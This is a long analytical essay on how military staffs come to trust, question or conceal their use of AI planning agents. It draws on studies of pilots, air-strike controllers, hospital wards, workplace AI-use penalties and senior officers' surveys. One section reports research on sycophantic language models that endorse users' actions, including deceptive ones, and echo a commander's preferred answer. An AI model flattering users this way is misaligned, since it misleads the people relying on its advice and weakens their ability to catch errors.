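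One safe landing is weak evidence that the machine is reliable. If the machine packed one parachute in a hundred badly, the supervisor would still land safely 99 times in 100. The soldiers learned more from his willingness to jump, because he knew the machine better than they did. Jumping also gave him a strong reason to look after the machine, and the random choice stopped him from keeping a good parachute for himself. By jumping, he both recommended the machine and exposed himself to its errors, so the story can't show which of these reassured the regiments.

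Balis and O'Neill expect this kind of vouching to weaken as systems spread and fewer users know a designer. Few of Maven's users are likely to have met anyone who built it. One remedy Balis and O'Neill describe is to bring developers closer to users, as French procurement does by letting certain units deal directly with AI providers. Data scientists similarly sat on US Transportation Command's operations floor during the Iran campaign, so an operator who doubted a tool could ask the person who had written it.

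### Pilots and a system that takes the controls

American test pilots knew the builders of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) well. The system could take control of their F-16s when they were about to hit the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that pilots crash working aircraft when they become disoriented or black out under G-forces. When only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, Auto-GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

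Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 experimental test pilots who had flown Auto-GCAS at least once during its thirty years of development. The pilots had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. They were aged 28 to 65, all were white and born in the United States, and 14 were men. They were too busy for the two-hour interviews the researchers had planned, so each completed an online questionnaire and then a one-hour interview. The team also watched test missions from briefing to debriefing and joined the pilots at conferences, meals and evenings out.

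The pilots said that, before they flew with Auto-GCAS, their high opinion of the people who had worked on it made them trust it more. Most of them strongly agreed with survey statements about good working relationships with the engineers and managers. They also said they were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it.

These are the pilots' own explanations, some given long after the event. A pilot who had come to like the system might well remember having respected its engineers all along. All 15 people in the study worked on the programme, so the researchers also had no comparison group of pilots who had never met an engineer. Still, the pilots' reasoning was sound, because someone who has watched an engineer find faults and admit mistakes has learned something about the software she writes. An officer who accepts an agent because a popular colleague likes it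 has learned much less, unless the colleague has checked its output.

Koltai and colleagues report that the credentials of Auto-GCAS's advocates also influenced its funding. The advocates had to overcome a belief among some in the Air Force that crashes into the ground weed out weak pilots, and a habit of funding combat systems before safety systems. They therefore presented Auto-GCAS as an improvement in combat as well as in safety.

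Vouching would not have made up for a system that kept interrupting. Pilots call an activation a "nuisance" when it comes before they think it necessary, and losing control of the aircraft that way is especially unwelcome. The developers found the 1.5-second threshold by having test pilots fly towards terrain and rate their anxiety at different times from impact. With an earlier threshold, the system would have left more margin but taken control from pilots who were about to pull up anyway. Pilots told the researchers that the system never activated sooner than they would have reacted themselves. Lyons and colleagues likewise found that test pilots' trust depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, on recovery manoeuvres like those a pilot would choose, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. The two papers come from one research team, so the second adds little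 independent confirmation.

Neither paper compares pilots who had experienced early nuisance activations with pilots who had not. The interviews therefore show that pilots hated the prospect of such activations and that the developers removed it, but not how much each false alarm would have reduced acceptance. Setting the alert threshold for a headquarters agent involves a similar choice. If the agent's alerts wake a major every night for slight changes in its estimate, staff will soon be unwilling to wake the major for them, but waiting until the agent is certain may leave too little time to move a crossing site.

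A bad experience with one machine may not reduce trust in others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports an experiment in which fighter pilots dealt with several drones, one of them unreliable. The unreliable drone took more mental effort to manage, but the researchers found no sign that it made the pilots think worse of the others. Joseph Lyons, who also worked on the Auto-GCAS studies, called for replication. If the result holds, the captain's major could distrust this agent and still judge the next one on its own performance.

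In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) moved from test pilots to Air Force F-16 pilots in general, interviewing them over the first year of a field study. Most of these pilots will never have the system save their life, so they depend on stories about pilots who have. The most prominent story came from Syria, where the system was credited with saving its first F-16 from certain collision. In Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, Lyons says he hopes the field study will help the Air Force deal with whatever undermines the calibration of trust. According to the same account, the researchers also hoped for more press articles like those about Syria. These hopes conflict slightly, because articles about rescues would raise trust even if it was already too high, since newspapers rarely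 report the flights on which a system did nothing useful.

### Ground controllers and the pilot who shares the risk

The French supervisor put his own body at risk, and American soldiers who call in air strikes have said they want pilots to do the same. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed and interviewed between 450 and 500 of these specialists in 2014 and early 2015. Some were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft on to targets near friendly troops, and others were joint fires observers, who help them. *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016) describes how participants chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in imagined missions that varied the risk to the aircrew, to troops on the ground, to the mission and to civilians.

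In Schneider and Macdonald's survey, almost 90 per cent of controllers preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, according to *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), which disputes the figure. Another critical reply, *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018), puts the share at 63 per cent when both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk. Schneider and Macdonald concluded that controllers wanted a "warm fuzzy" feeling that came from a pilot with "skin in the game", someone flying low enough to be in danger too.

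In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Their "trust" is close to what earlier sections call reliance, except that they measured stated preferences with no lives at stake. They say they wanted to explain these preferences without judging whether they were correct.

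The best evidence for the shared-risk explanation comes from an interview question that asked controllers whether they would rather have ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot inside. They chose the single crewed aircraft. Both options used the A-10, an attack plane built to support ground troops, so the gun and the airframe were the same. The pilot's view would differ, though. A remote pilot would see the battlefield through a camera, which CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, compares to looking through a soda straw. A controller might prefer the pilot in the cockpit because she can look out of the window.

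Preferences among crewed aircraft are also hard to explain by the risk to the pilot alone. More than 100 participants wrote in the name of a particular aircraft without being asked to, and 48 per cent of these answers were for the A-10. The F-16 got 9 per cent and the F-15 got 1 per cent, though their pilots can also die. Part of the gap could still reflect risk, because the A-10 flies lower and slower. But controllers also told Schneider and Macdonald that A-10 pilots train mainly to support ground troops, while pilots of the other jets divide their time among many missions. One controller said "the guy in the seat" mattered more than the aircraft. He was describing a specialist who knows the work, and a specialist could in principle do it remotely.

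Askonas and Howard (a former controller in Iraq) think most participants had little experience of drones. On average, only 20 per cent of the strikes or missions that participants had controlled involved uncrewed aircraft. Askonas and Howard also point out that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down a single fixed-wing aircraft supporting ground troops, so the pilots overhead had shared less danger than the controllers' language implied. One controller in the original research complained that frightened aircrews don't come. Remote pilots might even be bolder, because they can't be hurt.

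The survey only weakly supports the idea that familiarity would close the gap. Participants with an above-average share of uncrewed missions were slightly more favourable to drones, but chance could easily produce a difference that size (p = 0.308). Macdonald and Schneider also found that controllers had met the crew face to face before 12 per cent of crewed missions and 6 per cent of uncrewed ones, and had spoken by phone before 30 and 13 per cent. Among those with more than average contact with remote crews, the proportion who preferred uncrewed aircraft doubled, and so did the proportion with no preference. If contact made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 11 times in 100 (p = 0.1146), which falls short of the usual standard of evidence. The result doesn't show that contact is useless, because the group who preferred drones was small to begin with, which makes even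 a real doubling hard to detect, and controllers were not assigned to meet crews at random.

Anderson and colleagues, several of whom flew armed drones, respond to the survey with combat records. In the fight for Sirte in Libya, over 70 per cent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", near enough to friendly troops to risk injuring them, and some landed within 25 metres. At Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 missiles, about 40 per cent of the coalition's strikes there. Controllers were plainly willing to use drones, which contradicts any claim that troops refused to trust them but is weaker evidence about what troops preferred. The drones' small missiles and long hours overhead suited city fighting, and a controller under fire uses what is available. Much of the fighting also came after the survey closed, so attitudes could have changed.

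Their criticisms of the sample are harder to answer. Macdonald and Schneider recruited participants through other participants, which tends to bring in groups of friends who think alike. They also included fires observers, who aren't certified to direct strikes. About half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. The sample may therefore have favoured a pilot in the cockpit for reasons unrelated to shared danger.

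Shared risk probably contributed to the preference, because so many controllers brought it up themselves. Measuring how much it contributed would take an experiment that changes only where the pilot sits and keeps the aircraft, the camera and the pilot's training constant. Anderson and colleagues also object that a controller who calls a Reaper talks to a human being by radio, just as he would with a fighter. The survey is therefore mostly about trust in a person who works through a machine, and applying it to software takes an extra step. A planning agent can't share risk. If controllers do care about shared risk, they can only look for it in the people responsible for the agent, such as the supervisor with the parachute. A later experiment with service members, which Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes, loosely fits that reading, since their willingness to work alongside AI-enhanced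 weapons depended on oversight as well as on technical and operational considerations.

### Raising a doubt

Vouching can get a staff to use a good machine, but it can also make the machine's mistakes awkward to mention. Voice means raising a doubt or objection with someone who can act on it. A captain who complains about the agent to friends at breakfast, or writes his doubt in a log that nobody reads, has not exercised voice.

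Whether people speak up depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they do. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, defined psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as a belief, shared by the members of a team, that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as asking a question that makes you look ignorant or telling a colleague he is wrong. It differs from trust in a colleague because it concerns how the whole group will treat the person who speaks. In 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson found that members of teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from each other, for example by asking for help and discussing errors, and that this learning was associated with better performance.

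Edmondson's earlier study of medication errors in hospitals found that wards with better leadership and working relationships recorded more errors, most likely because their nurses were more willing to report them. By the same logic, a headquarters where staff log forty doubts a month about an agent may be functioning better than one where they log none. However, Edmondson studied civilians, and military rank gives staff additional reasons to stay silent.

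Doubts about a machine are in some ways easier to raise than doubts about a colleague, because the machine won't be hurt, stop speaking to you or write your next performance report. The cadets with a robot assistant objected to its moral guidance quite freely. Expressing general contempt for a machine carries little social risk, and in some units it probably helps people bond.

A specific objection is different because somebody has to act on it. Suppose an analyst thinks the agent has mistaken a fuel convoy for artillery. If her section head persuaded the division to adopt the agent, her objection also implies that his judgement was poor, or at least that he oversold it. The more the staff's trust rests on his word, the more personal her objection becomes. She could ask a colleague what he saw and why he ruled out a convoy, but if the agent gives no usable reasons, she has to set her own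 hunch against its record. A machine with a good record and a popular sponsor may therefore be harder to question than a mediocre colleague, while an unpopular machine that nobody has vouched for may be easier. The studies of pilots and ground controllers can't test this because they measured acceptance and preference and did not count the objections people kept to themselves.

At 03:40 the captain has to raise a doubt about the colonel's plan, and his main evidence comes from a machine agent. Citing the agent could protect him, since he can report what it found without claiming to know better than the colonel. But if the major thinks little of the agent, citing it could make the captain look gullible. If the major's most trusted sergeant had vouched for the agent last month, the major would take the same report more seriously.

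Sponsors can reduce the problem by involving likely critics early. BT used an AI decision-support tool to help replace Britain's telephone network. According to an interview in Balis and O'Neill, the project worked best when the longest-serving engineers, whom BT might have expected to be the most suspicious of AI, worked alongside the data experts. People who have helped find a system's faults can vouch for it with some knowledge, and their colleagues have already seen them criticise it without being punished.

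### Groups with a machine's advice

Discussion should help people catch a machine's errors, because several people have a chance to notice them. The civilians who were compared with the West Point cadets each followed wrong advice 18 per cent of the time. If three such people judged independently and then voted, the majority would follow wrong advice less than 9 per cent of the time. This improvement depends entirely on their independence. If two of them wait to hear the most confident one and then agree, the group is no more accurate than that one person.

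*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI model's recommendations in a civilian task, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups overturned a wrong recommendation, they were more confident about doing so than individuals were. Groups also gave the AI more of the credit for correct decisions than individuals did.

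Discussion therefore spread the machine's errors more than it corrected them, at least in this task. One plausible reason is that the recommendation was the only thing everyone in the group had in front of them. Someone who is unsure can agree with it without siding with another member, while someone who disagrees has to persuade the others. In a headquarters, the intelligence, operations and logistics sections may all read the same agent's assessment before a meeting and arrive in agreement. The commander could easily mistake this for three independent opinions. But staff officers also have specialist knowledge and have worked together before, so they might catch errors that Chiang's participants missed, and the result may not fully apply to them.

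In a 2024 follow-up, Chiang and colleagues gave groups a language model that played devil's advocate. They found some evidence that groups relied on the AI more appropriately when the model argued against the AI's recommendation. This could also make it easier for people to speak up, because the model has already raised an objection. An analyst who thinks the agent has misread a convoy finds it easier to agree with an objection than to raise one. But if the devil's advocate objects to everything, a staff would probably learn to ignore it, as they would an alarm that keeps going off for no reason.

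### Machines that agree with the user

Commercial language models often do the opposite and agree with whoever is using them, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives. Compared with people who talked to a less agreeable model, those who talked to an agreeable one became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers higher and trusted it more.

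The participants in the experiments were civilians with personal problems, and developers have since replaced many of the 2025 models. A planning agent that ranks crossing sites from sensor data may have no information about which site the commander prefers. The danger is greatest when she can talk to it. If she types that she favours the northern site and asks whether the plan is sound, she has revealed the answer she wants, and a model that tends to agree with its users is more likely to supply reasons for it. Participants trusted such a model more, so she can't rely on her own impression of the advice to detect the problem.

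Commanders could get agreeable advice long before language models existed. Balis and O'Neill describe commanders who demand fresh intelligence when the first report doesn't suit them, a practice they call "decision-based evidence making". A human analyst might eventually refuse or look uncomfortable, and a commander who knows her people would notice, but an agreeable model can produce a tenth version as easily as the first. A commander whose staff have stopped bringing her objections is especially exposed, because the model seems to offer a second opinion that isn't shaped by fear of her. If its answer merely reflects the preference in her question, she'll go into the morning briefing more certain of the northern site, and the captain will find it even harder to mention the artillery.

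## Rank, expertise and fear of losing standing

Concern for his standing with colleagues can make an officer reluctant to let anyone know he consulted an agent, even when he believes it is right. It can also keep him from objecting when he believes the agent is wrong, for example if the colonel who introduced it is in the room. A survey that measured only his trust in the agent would miss this concern.

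### Status, rank, authority and expertise

Status is the respect and deference a person receives from others. Rank is the grade a service awards, shown on the uniform. Formal authority is the right to make the decisions that come with a post, such as choosing a crossing site. Expertise is what a person knows and can do, whether or not others recognize it.

Armies try to keep rank, authority, expertise and status together by promoting people who know their work and giving them authority to match. New software can separate them within months. Suppose a sergeant has run a division's planning agent since it arrived, and she knows that it tends to mistake fuel trucks for rocket launchers on wet roads. The colonel who runs operations has seen two demonstrations. He has the rank and the authority to put a site in the plan, but she has the expertise. Either could have the status, depending on whom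 the planners turn to when the agent reports launchers near the river. If they turn to her, she has status on that subject, and her opinion may count for more than his. If they turn to him, what she knows about fuel trucks may never come up.

Status also depends on who is present. A sergeant who settles arguments among the planners may go unheard when a general visits. People guard their status daily because an officer can lose much of it in one bad briefing, whereas taking away an officer's rank requires a formal process.

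A machine agent can threaten status in at least three ways, and each gives people a reason to behave differently.

| What the person fears | Expected behaviour | What the system's log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Looking less able for relying on the machine | Rejecting its advice, or using it and hiding the fact | Assessments opened but never credited |
| Losing the work that earned respect | Rejecting its advice, demanding more tests, redoing its work by hand | Few acceptances and many reported faults |
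| Contradicting the senior who endorsed it | Accepting its advice without mentioning doubts | Nearly everything accepted, with few comments |

In such a log, an officer who uses the agent's advice but hides it appears to have rejected it, and one who accepts the advice without voicing his doubts appears to agree with it. Concealment also deprives other people of a check. If the captain presents the agent's assessment as his own reading of the imagery, the colonel will think a trained analyst has studied the pictures.

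### Looking less able for using the machine

The evidence on fear of losing standing comes from civilians. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) explains the fear by how people judge effort and ability. When a captain writes a good estimate alone, readers credit him with both. When software helps, a good estimate takes less of either, so readers can't tell how much he contributed and tend to assume it was little.

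*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025) reports the three researchers' four experiments, which had more than 4,400 participants recruited online. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to disclose which tool they had used. In the second, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups.

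In the third experiment, participants playing hiring managers chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI favoured candidates who didn't either, while managers who frequently used AI leaned towards daily users. Some of the non-users may have expected AI users to do worse rather than looked down on them, but the candidate loses the job for either reason.

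In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review the same piece of code, varying only the account of how its author had produced it. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated that author's competence 9 per cent lower on average, which would turn a 5 on a seven-point scale into about 4.6. One such rating would not end a career, but a staff officer's reputation consists of many small judgements, and selection boards often have to choose between nearly equal candidates.

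Doctors are a closer comparison to commanders, because other people's lives depend on their judgement and they have long used decision aids. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for invented family doctors, some of whom said they used AI and others that they never did. Participants rated the AI users as less warm and less competent and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The paper also cites research in which fellow doctors thought less of colleagues who disclosed using AI. But a patient choosing from an advertisement knows almost nothing else about the doctor, whereas a commander has usually watched her staff work for months. Jessica Reif told Dolan that her own studies have the same limit, because participants were giving their first impression of a stranger, and that the penalty might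 be weaker for someone with a long reputation for hard work.

The penalty also depends on the task. In Reif's fourth experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual job, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. For the digital job the penalty disappeared, and participants thought AI users slightly better suited to it. In a separate project, summarised in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticised the use of AI far less for practical work such as coding or scheduling than for tasks that bind people together. If this pattern holds in the military, an officer who has an agent write to a dead soldier's parents could lose a great deal of respect, while an analyst who has one search ten thousand intercepts overnight should lose little, since nobody expects her to read them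 all.

Researchers disagree about who is penalised most for using AI. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that observers see AI as a normal convenience when members of advantaged groups use it and as a cover for incompetence when others do. This fits the code review study, in which engineers penalised women and older authors more heavily. But Reif and colleagues varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 versions of their descriptions and found that the penalty was no worse for any group. In the medical study, too, the penalty hardly depended on who the doctor was. The code reviewers worked in an occupation with strong stereotypes about who is good at it, which might explain the difference. None of these studies varied military rank. If the argument about advantage applies to rank, a colonel who consults the agent will look modern, but a lieutenant who does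 so will look lazy and have more reason to hide it.

In *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, coworkers gave less help to a colleague they saw as dependent on AI. An analyst with that reputation might get little help from the logistics section when the agent fails and she needs it most.

This probably matters less in headquarters that use the agent routinely. Frequent AI users in the Duke experiments were less inclined to call other users lazy, and American staffs now include many frequent users. An order to use the system should weaken the penalty further, because people can judge someone's diligence by her use of the system only if that use was voluntary. Fear of looking less able should therefore be strongest where use is optional and uneven, as it tends to be in a system's first months.

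### Losing the work that earned respect

An agent that drafts courses of action in under a minute does work that experienced planners spent years learning to do well. Planners whose colleagues admired them for this skill lose some of their reputation if they accept the agent, and perhaps some of their staff.

"Gunfire at Sea", an essay by the historian Elting Morison, describes the best-known military case of this kind. Because warships roll, naval gunners in the 1890s waited for the roll to bring their sights on to the target and tried to fire at that instant. They rarely hit anything. In 1899, five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship about 1,600 yards away and hit it twice, both times in the sails. By then a British captain, Percy Scott, had changed the gearing on his guns so that a gunner could keep the barrel on the target throughout the roll, a method called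 continuous-aim firing. He had also fitted a telescopic sight that the recoil did not drive into the gunner's eye. In 1905, a single American gunner using the method scored 15 hits in one minute at the same range, on a target 75 feet by 25.

William Sims, a junior American officer on the China station, learned the method from Scott and sent 13 reports about it to Washington over two years. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's guns, at first ignored him. Later it replied that American equipment was as good as British, so any fault must lie in the crews' training, and that continuous aim was impossible. The bureau had run a test that seemed to prove continuous aim impossible, but on dry land, where men had to heave the gun's whole weight up and down. At sea the gun tends to stay where it is while the ship rolls around it, so the men need less force to keep it on target.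 Sims finally bypassed his superiors and wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in 1902 to take charge of target practice.

Morison thought the officers in Washington identified with the equipment they had designed, and so took criticism of the guns personally. He also described the navy as a society with a settled order that better gunnery would disturb. The story fits the prediction that people reject a machine that devalues their work. It also shows how such rejection can look in an organisation that prides itself on technical judgement, since officers at the bureau could ask for a test without having to say they felt threatened.

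The case has problems as evidence about machine agents, though. Scott's gear gave no advice and replaced nobody. It made the gunner's skill matter more, so the gunners gained standing while the designers lost it. The designers may also have made an honest mistake in physics. Sims was junior, far away and notoriously rude, and his superiors might have dismissed any proposal he made in that tone. The case is also subject to selection bias, because historians rarely write about bureaus that correctly rejected bad ideas.

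The gunners' experience may be the more useful example for a headquarters. If people reject machines because they fear losing respected work, those who expect a machine to bring them respect should welcome it. A planner whose colleagues admire her for finding the flaw in an agent's plan has less to lose than one who hears that anyone could now do her job.

When military work changes, respect for the people who do it can be slow to follow, as it was for drone crews. In February 2013 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for people who affected combat from a distance, such as drone operators and cyber specialists, and ranked it above the Bronze Star. Veterans' groups protested that it would outrank medals that troops had earned under fire. Two months later his successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal and replaced it with a small device to pin on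 existing medals. The protesters objected to honouring a remote contribution above physical danger, though they did not generally deny that drone crews made a difference in battle. Similarly, some ground controllers wanted a pilot who shared their risk.

The quarrel is evidence that a service can depend on a machine while giving less honour to the people who operate it. It is weak evidence about reliance itself, because many of the protesters had fought on the ground, where drones had not taken over their work, and the Air Force kept using drones heavily throughout. Ambitious officers notice which jobs are honoured less. If the planners who build courses of action by hand get the good postings and the agent's operators don't, the operators will be the people who couldn't get anything better, and the staff will then have a sound reason to doubt them.

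### Contradicting the senior who endorsed the machine

People are less willing to use a machine when they fear looking less able or losing respected work. Once a senior officer has praised it, though, fear of contradicting him makes them more willing to use it, since any objection then reflects on him.

Aviation has the longest record of juniors failing to challenge seniors. A 1994 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge another's error. The captain was flying in more than four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take about equal turns. First officers finding it harder to correct a captain than the reverse would explain this imbalance, but the imbalance doesn't prove it, since captains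 may keep the difficult flights for themselves and some first officers may not have noticed the error.

In January 1982 Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in heavy snow. Ice had blocked the probes that measured pressure at the engines, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer told the captain four times during the take-off run that something was not right. The captain disagreed, and at one point the first officer said that maybe it was right after all. The captain let the take-off continue, and the aircraft hit a bridge and sank in the Potomac, killing seventy-eight people.

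The first officer did object, and a record of objections would have included his. But he phrased his objection as a worry, partly withdrew it, and left the captain to decide what it meant. Staff officers are likely to do something similar when their colonel likes an agent. They may call its assessment "interesting" or say that "it might be worth another look". A colonel who wants to hear that the system works can easily take such remarks as agreement.

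Automation can make people less likely to challenge a recommendation, even when no senior has endorsed it. In a commentary for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, describes NASA experiments in which some crews used a paper checklist and others used an electronic one that prompted them with decisions. When the prompts were wrong, crews with the electronic checklist followed them more often and talked less with each other before acting. Each pilot may have taken the prompt as settling the matter, or neither may have wanted to be the one who slowed things down. The second explanation would involve status, but comparing the checklists can't distinguish between the two.

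The aviation record supports only part of the argument. It shows that juniors soften or withhold challenges to seniors, and that crews challenge automated prompts too little. It doesn't show that a senior's praise for a machine makes juniors accept more of its errors, because pilots know each other's rank but seldom have to defend a new system that one of them sponsored. The West Point aircraft-identification experiment doesn't settle this either, because Kahn and colleagues never told the cadets that someone of a particular rank had recommended the adviser. Researchers could test the effect directly at little cost by giving several staffs the same flawed recommendation and counting the objections. They could tell some staffs that the commanding general admires the system, tell others that a fellow captain does, and tell the rest nothing.

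Some evidence suggests that officers will go along with machines they privately doubt. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, called it a serious problem that officers could approve technologies they did not trust. He has since suggested one reason why this might happen. People sometimes form their attitude to a machine by watching how others treat it, and their trust may be partly a performance. He expects this effect to be strong in armed forces because leaders set the norms that subordinates follow.

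### What senior officers said about AI

Lushenko's main study measured trust, and it is one of few that reached officers with decades of service. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will draw future generals and admirals. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, a method that shows people complete descriptions of something and varies many features at once, so that the analyst can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a war against a peer enemy. The descriptions varied nine features at random:

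- where it operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), what it was for, how precise it was and how much a human controlled it
- how many civilians died, how many friendly troops it saved and how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it, and which other country had adopted it.

After each description, the officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, for more than 800 ratings in total, according to his Modern War Institute article *Trust but verify*.

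Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. The highest level lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. Increasing precision from moderate to the maximum raised trust by 0.11. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person, and by more when the purpose was a strike. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with none. Trust did not differ meaningfully by where the system operated or which other country had it, even when that country was China or Russia.

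Lushenko stresses that the officers were sceptical. He had expected this, partly because military organisations tend to be conservative about technology that threatens established cultures and missions, a concern close to the fear of losing respected work. Yet their average trust was about 0.65, or 3.6 on the five-point scale, and still about 0.59 for fully autonomous systems. It fell to 0.47, just under the midpoint, with the highest number of civilian deaths. This looks more like conditional trust than an effort to protect their own roles.

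Rank made a difference only "to a limited degree", which Lushenko attributes to a strong common professional outlook among senior officers. But most of the officers in the sample were between 36 and 55 and all were attending a war college, so the study compared only people near the top of the profession. Even a strong effect of rank would be hard to detect across such a narrow range.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. According to *Trust but verify*, the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

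Fear of losing respected work would predict this, because cadets have not yet built up expertise that a machine could devalue. But several other explanations would predict it too. The senior officers were older, had grown up with different technology, and had probably seen more equipment fail. Many had also held posts in which they would answer for a wrong target, which no cadet had. Separating these explanations would require comparing officers of the same age and rank, only some of whom specialise in the work the machine does. For example, an artillery planner and a personnel officer could both assess an agent that plans artillery fires.

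The experiment also provides less evidence about advice than its title suggests. Lushenko presents the results as evidence on AI in strategic decision-making, but the officers read about a technology in use by Army forces, with a platform, a purpose and a casualty count. None of these features described a recommendation that an officer had to accept or question in front of other people. Lushenko suggests that anyone who doubts the results apply at the strategic level could rerun the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Each officer also answered without colleagues watching, when fear of losing standing should matter least.

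### One warning in three settings

The river-crossing case shows how the setting could change the response to the same machine. The agent warns that enemy artillery has moved within range of the northern site. In the first setting, the captain reads the warning alone on the night shift and can add it to the morning estimate without facing anyone. In the second, the warning appears during a briefing, in front of the colonel who presented the northern plan and has never commented on the agent. In the third, the same colonel told the whole staff the day before that the agent is the best analyst in the division.

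Suppose the agent issues 100 such warnings over a year, of which 60 are right, and the captain judges right and wrong warnings alike correctly four times in five. Alone, he passes on the ones he believes. In front of the colonel he loses his nerve half the time, so he passes on only half of the warnings he believes. After the praise, he passes on everything because he doesn't want to be the one doubting the agent the colonel favours. These numbers are invented, and the results depend on them.

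| Setting | Right warnings passed on (of 60) | Wrong warnings passed on (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 48 | 8 |
| In front of the colonel | 24 | 4 |
| After the colonel's praise | 60 | 40 |

When the colonel is simply present, the captain holds back 24 correct warnings that he believed and would have passed on if he were alone. With the praise, he passes on all 24, plus 12 correct warnings he would have wrongly dismissed alone and 32 false alarms he would have stopped. This may be worthwhile if the commander can check a warning in five minutes, because missing the artillery is far worse than a wasted check. If each check takes a reconnaissance flight, the staff will soon run out of aircraft. Either way, the captain no longer contributes anything, and the division could have sent the agent's warnings straight to the commander.

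Suppose a colonel praises an agent in a speech, and the next day it warns against his plan for the northern site. A captain who believes the warning can report that the agent has changed its assessment, which is much easier than telling the colonel that the site is a mistake. The colonel then has to give up either his plan or some of his enthusiasm for the agent. But if the captain thinks the agent has mistaken fuel trucks for guns, he hesitates to say so, even though his doubt would save the colonel's plan, because it would undermine the speech.

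The captain still cares about his standing when he is alone. He might check the imagery, find the guns and report them without mentioning the agent, so that the major thinks the captain spotted them himself. The estimate would be right, but nobody else would learn that the agent had been right too, and the major would go on thinking little of the agent.

When praising the agent, the colonel could have said that it found the convoy last week but got the minefield wrong, and asked people to tell him when they thought it was making that kind of mistake again. A captain who objected would then be doing what the colonel had asked. In a commentary for the Modern War Institute, Hay similarly urges leaders to question AI in a disciplined way in front of their subordinates. His advice draws on Army leadership doctrine, and he wants the Army to study how soldiers work with AI at its combat training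 centres, where they are tired, short of time and surrounded by people who outrank them.

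## What an institution teaches its people to do with a machine's answer

The captain on the night shift, his major and the colonel will all leave the division in a year or two. Their replacements will inherit the agent and learn within weeks, often without anyone telling them, whether people there wake a senior officer for a machine's warning. If officers in other divisions behave the same way, one colonel's speech or one major's temper can't explain the behavior.

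Institutional culture is the set of shared assumptions about right conduct, written or not, that members of an organisation learn and pass on. For a machine agent, the most important assumption is what people should do with its answer by default, when nothing about the case stands out. Some staffs act on the answer unless something looks wrong, while others check it first.

Written policy, training and the mood of a unit can all produce the same behaviour as culture. A policy might require the captain to confirm any artillery warning with a second source. Training might teach him how to find the reports behind an assessment. The mood of a unit depends largely on who is in charge, so a new major could change it in a month. Culture is shared across units and outlasts the people in them. It is easiest to see when people in many units ignore a policy, because then neither the policy nor one commander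 explains what they do. When policy, training and culture all encourage the same behaviour, an outsider can't tell which of them people are following.

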